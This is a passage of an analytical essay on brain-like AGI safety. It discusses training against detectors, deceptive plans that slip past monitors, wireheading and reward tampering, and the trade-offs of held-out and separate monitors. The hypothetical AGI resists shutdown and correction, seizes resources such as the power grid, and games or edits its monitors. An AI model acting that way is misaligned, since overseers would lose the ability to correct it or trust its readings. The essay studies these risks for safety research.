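Other writers later asked how much this pressure depends on the design. In March 2026, *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, by the LessWrong user williawa, argued that some methods of training against a detector erode its accuracy much faster than others. If a model attempts a task 32 times and an accurate detector flags 16 of the attempts as cheating, very few of the other 16 will have fooled the detector, so rewarding those 16 will mostly reinforce honest work.

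This argument is strongest when honest attempts earn as much reward as cheating. If 15 of the 16 unflagged attempts were honest and earned a reward of 3, while the other cheated and earned 5, repeated training could still increase the share of undetected cheating. Williawa also accepts that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence that is trying to subvert the detector.

In the comments on Byrnes's post, williawa ranked four methods from worst to best. The worst lets training adjust the model's internal activity directly to lower the detector's reading. The next uses the reading only to set the reward, and the third also runs the detector on a frozen copy of the model, which training can't change. The best is Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires, though williawa expects it to be hard to achieve with language models. Another commenter suggested gradient routing, a technique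 that could send updates from the detector only to the parts of a network responsible for desires, but it isn't clear that a language model has such parts. The designers of a brain-like AGI would build the separation in from the start.

A frozen copy would be difficult to use with a brain-like AGI. A language model's frozen copy can read the same text as the model in training, but a brain-like AGI might produce no text. A frozen detector connected directly to the AGI's world-model would become less accurate as its concepts changed.

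*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026) is "vaguely positive" about Byrnes's idea, although its author admits to not understanding it very well. It quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who worries more about detectors that developers regularly retrain than about fixed ones. Developers can probably train a new detector after a model evades a fixed one, but if they keep retraining the detector while they train against it, the model may end up with no representation that any simple detector can read. Thought assessors retrain continually, so Nanda's concern would apply to them if the separation between beliefs and desires failed.

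The July reply, *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, makes the contrast between brains and language models less sharp. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, each update is proportional to

(reward − expected reward) × (the change that would make this output more likely)

The detector affects only the reward, a single number that can make an output more or less likely in future. The calculation contains no term that specifies how to produce the same output with different internal activity. The July post calls this missing term direct pressure and what remains indirect pressure. The indirect pressure is much like the pressure in Byrnes's correction, since both systems repeat whatever avoids the penalty. However, each update to a language model can change its beliefs as well as its desires, whereas a reward in Byrnes's design changes only the desires.

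### The planner's search for high scores

Even without a penalty for setting off an alarm, the AGI would search for thoughts that score well. Byrnes describes the part of the brain that generates thoughts as working against the thought assessors. Once, when his boss yelled at him, he very much didn't want to cry, but his assessors rated crying as appropriate, and he cried. People can also influence their assessors indirectly. Byrnes can't cry just by deciding to, but he can produce a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain.

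The same search can exploit errors in valence. A thought can score well because it is good or because the assessors overrate it, and the search doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose an AGI compares plans that are all truly worth 0, and that its assessors' errors are random, average zero and typically have a size of about 1 (a standard deviation of 1, in a bell-shaped distribution). The AGI picks the plan with the highest score:

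| Plans compared | Average score of the winner | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 |

An overseer who tested the assessors on randomly chosen plans would find no bias. But the overseer mostly needs to know about the plans the AGI selects, and those would have the largest errors. A faster or more imaginative AGI would compare more plans, which would make the problem worse. Real plans differ in true value, which would reduce the effect. Their errors also wouldn't be independent, and if many plans shared one large error, the search could find it sooner.

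Normally, the AGI would learn from this kind of mistake by carrying out the plan, receiving less reward than it expected, and lowering its estimate for next time. *Reward Function Design* points out that this correction comes too late for some plans. If the AGI has already copied itself to another server or edited its reward function, lowering the estimate won't undo the harm.

### What the AGI avoids noticing

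Byrnes acknowledges another gap in his separation of beliefs and desires. Desires can't rewrite beliefs directly, but they influence what a system looks at, and therefore the evidence that shapes its beliefs. *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* gives the example of someone who would like their wallet to be full of cash, but opens it, sees that it isn't, and believes what they see. Wanting something to be true usually isn't enough to make a person believe it. But someone who wants to believe that a political group is violent can search for stories about its violence, read the first 50, and avoid thinking about how they chose them. They will then sincerely believe that the group is violent.

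An AGI could distort the signals by being selective about which evidence it reads about its overseers. Suppose it wants to work without keeping a log, and it has access to 100 messages on the subject, 80 of which object. If it reads only the other 20, its world-model will learn that people rarely mind, and it will have predicted what it read quite accurately. An approval assessor that learned from the same 20 messages would give unlogged work a high reading. The AGI wouldn't be hiding anything, because it would sincerely expect people to approve.

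The avoidance can begin before the AGI sees any unwelcome evidence. People learn from experience that taking a good counterargument seriously may leave them in doubt. If they dislike being in doubt, the idea of reading the argument becomes unappealing, so they probably won't read it.

Desires may also affect which category a plan falls into. Byrnes thinks the brain groups things into concepts by similarity, and that valence is one of the features it compares. For example, someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Two people may also use the word "religion" for different concepts, one that includes approval and one that includes dislike. His evidence is mostly everyday examples like these rather than experiments.

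A detector that looks for an AGI's concept of deception could fail if the AGI uses valence to classify its plans. Suppose the AGI describes each plan by two numbers. The first is 1 if the plan leaves someone with a false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the plan's valence. A typical deception is (1, −3), and a typical helpful message is (0, +3). The AGI considers misleading someone by omitting an awkward fact from a report, and it finds the idea appealing, so the plan is (1, +3). This differs from a typical deception by 6 but from a typical helpful message by only 1. The AGI would therefore classify the omission as a helpful message, and the detector would not flag it. If the AGI used only the first number, the plan would match a typical deception exactly.

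The AGI might also understand a situation without having the reaction its designers wanted. Byrnes suggests a human parallel, though he says it may be controversial. He thinks many autistic adults find innate social reactions, such as the jolt from eye contact, so intense that from early childhood they learn to direct their attention in ways that avoid them. They can still work out that someone is angry, but they don't have the immediate reaction. Similarly, an AGI that had learned to avoid an unpleasant alarm reaction might know that a plan would mislead people but think about it in a way that kept the assessor's output misleadingly low.

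Designers could try to counter these habits as Byrnes advises people to, by making the thought of being wrong less unpleasant and the habit of checking more attractive. Byrnes notes that people rarely fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. An AGI would likewise learn to avoid false beliefs that quickly caused it trouble. But a false belief that its overseers don't mind unlogged work might cause it no trouble for years, especially if they never found out about the work.

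### Seizing the reward signal

An AGI that understood its own design could change the signals directly. The best-known example is wireheading, in which the AGI sets its own reward as high as possible.

According to Byrnes, an AGI would want to wirehead only if its world-model contained a concept of its reward and its value function had learned to like that concept. He distinguishes a strong drive to wirehead, which outweighs everything else, from a weak one, which competes with other desires. Most people seem to have only the weak kind, since they want to feel good but also care about other things.

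A wireheading AGI is dangerous before it sets its reward to the maximum, while it can still plan. It might realize that if it simply changed the number, people would notice, shut it down and repair the fault. It would then have a reason to take control of its surroundings first, and Byrnes imagines it seizing the power grid or building a second AI as a guard. Once the reward stays at its maximum, the AGI can't use it to tell good thoughts from bad ones, so it can no longer plan. For this reason, Byrnes thinks it is partly right to see a wireheading AGI as useless but harmless.

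Suppose wireheading brings a reward of 100 a day. If the AGI starts immediately and its overseers stop it after one day, it gets 100. If it first spends 30 days preparing in secret, it might have a 50% chance of wireheading undisturbed for 1,000 days, worth 50,000 on average. An AGI that added up future rewards without discounting would strongly prefer to prepare. One that predicted only its next reward, as Byrnes thinks the brain roughly does, would value the quick plan at 100 and the careful one at 50. Even so, the thought of being shut down might make the quick plan unappealing enough that the AGI looks for a better one.

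Separate value outputs wouldn't necessarily expose a plan to overwrite the number that records human approval, because the AGI's approval assessor would correctly predict a very high number. To the overseers, the AGI would appear to expect people to be delighted. Once the AGI was wireheading, its reward would stay at the maximum, as it expected, so a monitor of prediction errors would show nothing unusual. A value stuck at its maximum would be suspicious, but by then the AGI might already have secured its position.

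An AGI might also tamper with its reward to protect its current goals. *Reward Function Design* compares this to people with addictions who stay sober by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, or naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. Their value function already assigns a negative value to the addictive drug, and they change their reward to match. This is admirable in a person, but designers would see an AGI that did the same as resisting correction. If it expected a new penalty to change what it wanted, it might disable the penalty or sabotage the process that updates its desires. It might also edit a thought assessor directly, and the overseers would then see whatever reading the AGI had chosen.

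Designers could reduce the risk of wireheading by limiting how closely the AGI's desires match its reward. The simplest method would be to stop updating the desires after a certain time, but this would leave the value readings permanently wrong about anything new. Byrnes considers the method too crude and prefers to block only certain kinds of update, though he has no complete solution. If reward shapes the desires too strongly, the AGI exploits errors in the reward, for instance by threatening people until they give it good ratings, but if the influence is too weak, the AGI's goals depend heavily on accidents of its early experience.

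### Keeping some readings out of training

The most widely recommended defence is to use some readings only for checking the AGI and never for training it. Matt MacDermott gives an example with numbers, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes. Suppose that 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned AIs. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but training can easily find ways around it. For 100 training ideas, the results would be:

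| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AIs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Misaligned AIs | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

If the developer penalizes failing the test during training, the AIs learn to pass it, and only about 10% of them are aligned, as before. If the developer instead trains the AIs without the test, then tests them and discards those that fail, half of the remaining AIs are aligned.

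This is a large improvement, but it requires much more training. Only 18% of the AIs pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does, and each would take a year or more if Byrnes is right about training times. An AI that passed would still have a 50% chance of being misaligned, and repeating the process with the same test would not change that.

The AGI uses valence and its components to choose its thoughts, so the overseers can't keep these signals out of its decisions. They can keep out only outputs that exist purely for monitoring, and even these may soon influence what the AGI does. Suppose a monitoring output detects a deceptive plan and the overseers stop the AGI. If the AGI finds interruptions unpleasant, it learns to avoid the kinds of thought that lead to them, which means the overseers have unintentionally trained it against the monitoring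 output.

The overseers could record the alarm and do nothing, but the plan would then go ahead. They could also stop the AGI and restore a copy saved before the alarm. The copy would have no memory of the interruption, which would prevent the AGI from learning about the monitor, but it would also lose everything useful the AGI had learned since the copy was saved. If the restored AGI kept producing deceptive plans and the overseers kept restarting it until no alarm went off, they would again be selecting for plans that the alarm missed.

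*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes stricter rules for developers who do train against a reading. They shouldn't train the system's capabilities during or after that stage, because the system might relearn the bad behaviour in a sneakier form. They should also run their safety evaluations on the version from before that stage. A brain-like AGI would keep learning as it worked, so its developers could follow the first rule only by switching off much of that learning.

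Readings can also become less informative even when nobody trains against them. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that language models trained only to produce safe-looking outputs could also learn to write safe-looking reasoning. This can happen because the habit of looking safe may spread from the output to the reasoning, and because safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces the reasoning before it. Something similar could happen in a brain-like AGI, because temporal-difference learning passes value back from a reward to the thoughts that preceded it. If innocent-looking thoughts tended to lead to behaviour that people approved of, the AGI would come to prefer such thoughts, whether or not they were innocent.

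### Hiding the reward from the world-model

One reader of Byrnes's work suggested not giving the reward signal to the AGI's world-model. People can plan to feel good because they are aware of feeling good. An AGI without this input might never form a concept of its reward, and so might never want to wirehead. Withholding valence too would keep it from directly affecting how the AGI groups things into concepts, so the AGI would be less likely to miscategorize an appealing deception.

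The same reader called the arrangement unstable because it would fail as soon as the AGI looked at the variables in its own program. The AGI might not even need to look, since it could infer that it had a reward signal by reading a description of its design or studying how its own preferences changed over time. Byrnes has imagined a more direct arrangement in which engineers find the concept of feeling good in the world-model and disconnect it from the thought assessors. They would have to find every version of the concept and check that new ones didn't form as the AGI learned.

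The arrangement would also make the AGI less able to describe itself. Without a copy of the valence signal in its world-model, it would have to infer its motives from its behaviour, so its answers to questions about them would be less reliable. And hiding the signal wouldn't stop valence from steering the AGI's attention, because valence does that through the control signal, which the AGI needs to think.

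### Using separate monitors

Several monitors are harder to fool than one if they make different mistakes. In MacDermott's example, adding a second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave about 8 aligned AIs and 1 misaligned one from the original 100, so 90% of those that passed both tests would be aligned. The developer would have to train about 11 AIs for each one that passed. If the second test missed the same misaligned AIs as the first, it would not catch any more of them.

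A monitor that shares the AGI's mistakes will tend to overrate the plan the AGI picks. In the planner's search, the AGI picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans and overrated it by 3.2 on average. Suppose a separate monitor, which doesn't influence the choice, scores the same plans with errors of the same typical size. On average, it will rate the chosen plan correctly if its errors are unrelated to the assessors', but overrate it by about 1.6 if the correlation is 0.5. A monitor that learned from the same experiences as the AGI could easily have a correlation that high.

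Measuring the overlap is difficult. The July post notes that two monitors can be related because they share blind spots, or because training against one makes both less accurate. Developers might discover the second relationship only after both monitors had become less accurate. A commenter on the post warns that developers who train on each method in turn could eventually have no reliable ones left.

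Monitors that use different kinds of evidence, such as a record of the AGI's changes to its files, should overlap less. Keeping that record on a separate machine that the AGI couldn't alter would also help against tampering, because the record would stay unchanged if the AGI overwrote its own approval signal. But the record would show only what had already happened, whereas valence is attractive mainly because it can be read before the AGI acts.

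An AGI can also game a separate monitor once it knows about it. If the AGI expects an alarm to stop its plan, it will expect less reward from any plan likely to trigger the alarm, and its search will favour plans that it expects the monitor to miss. Overseers could keep the monitor secret, but they would have to hide its effects too, including any pattern in when they intervened.
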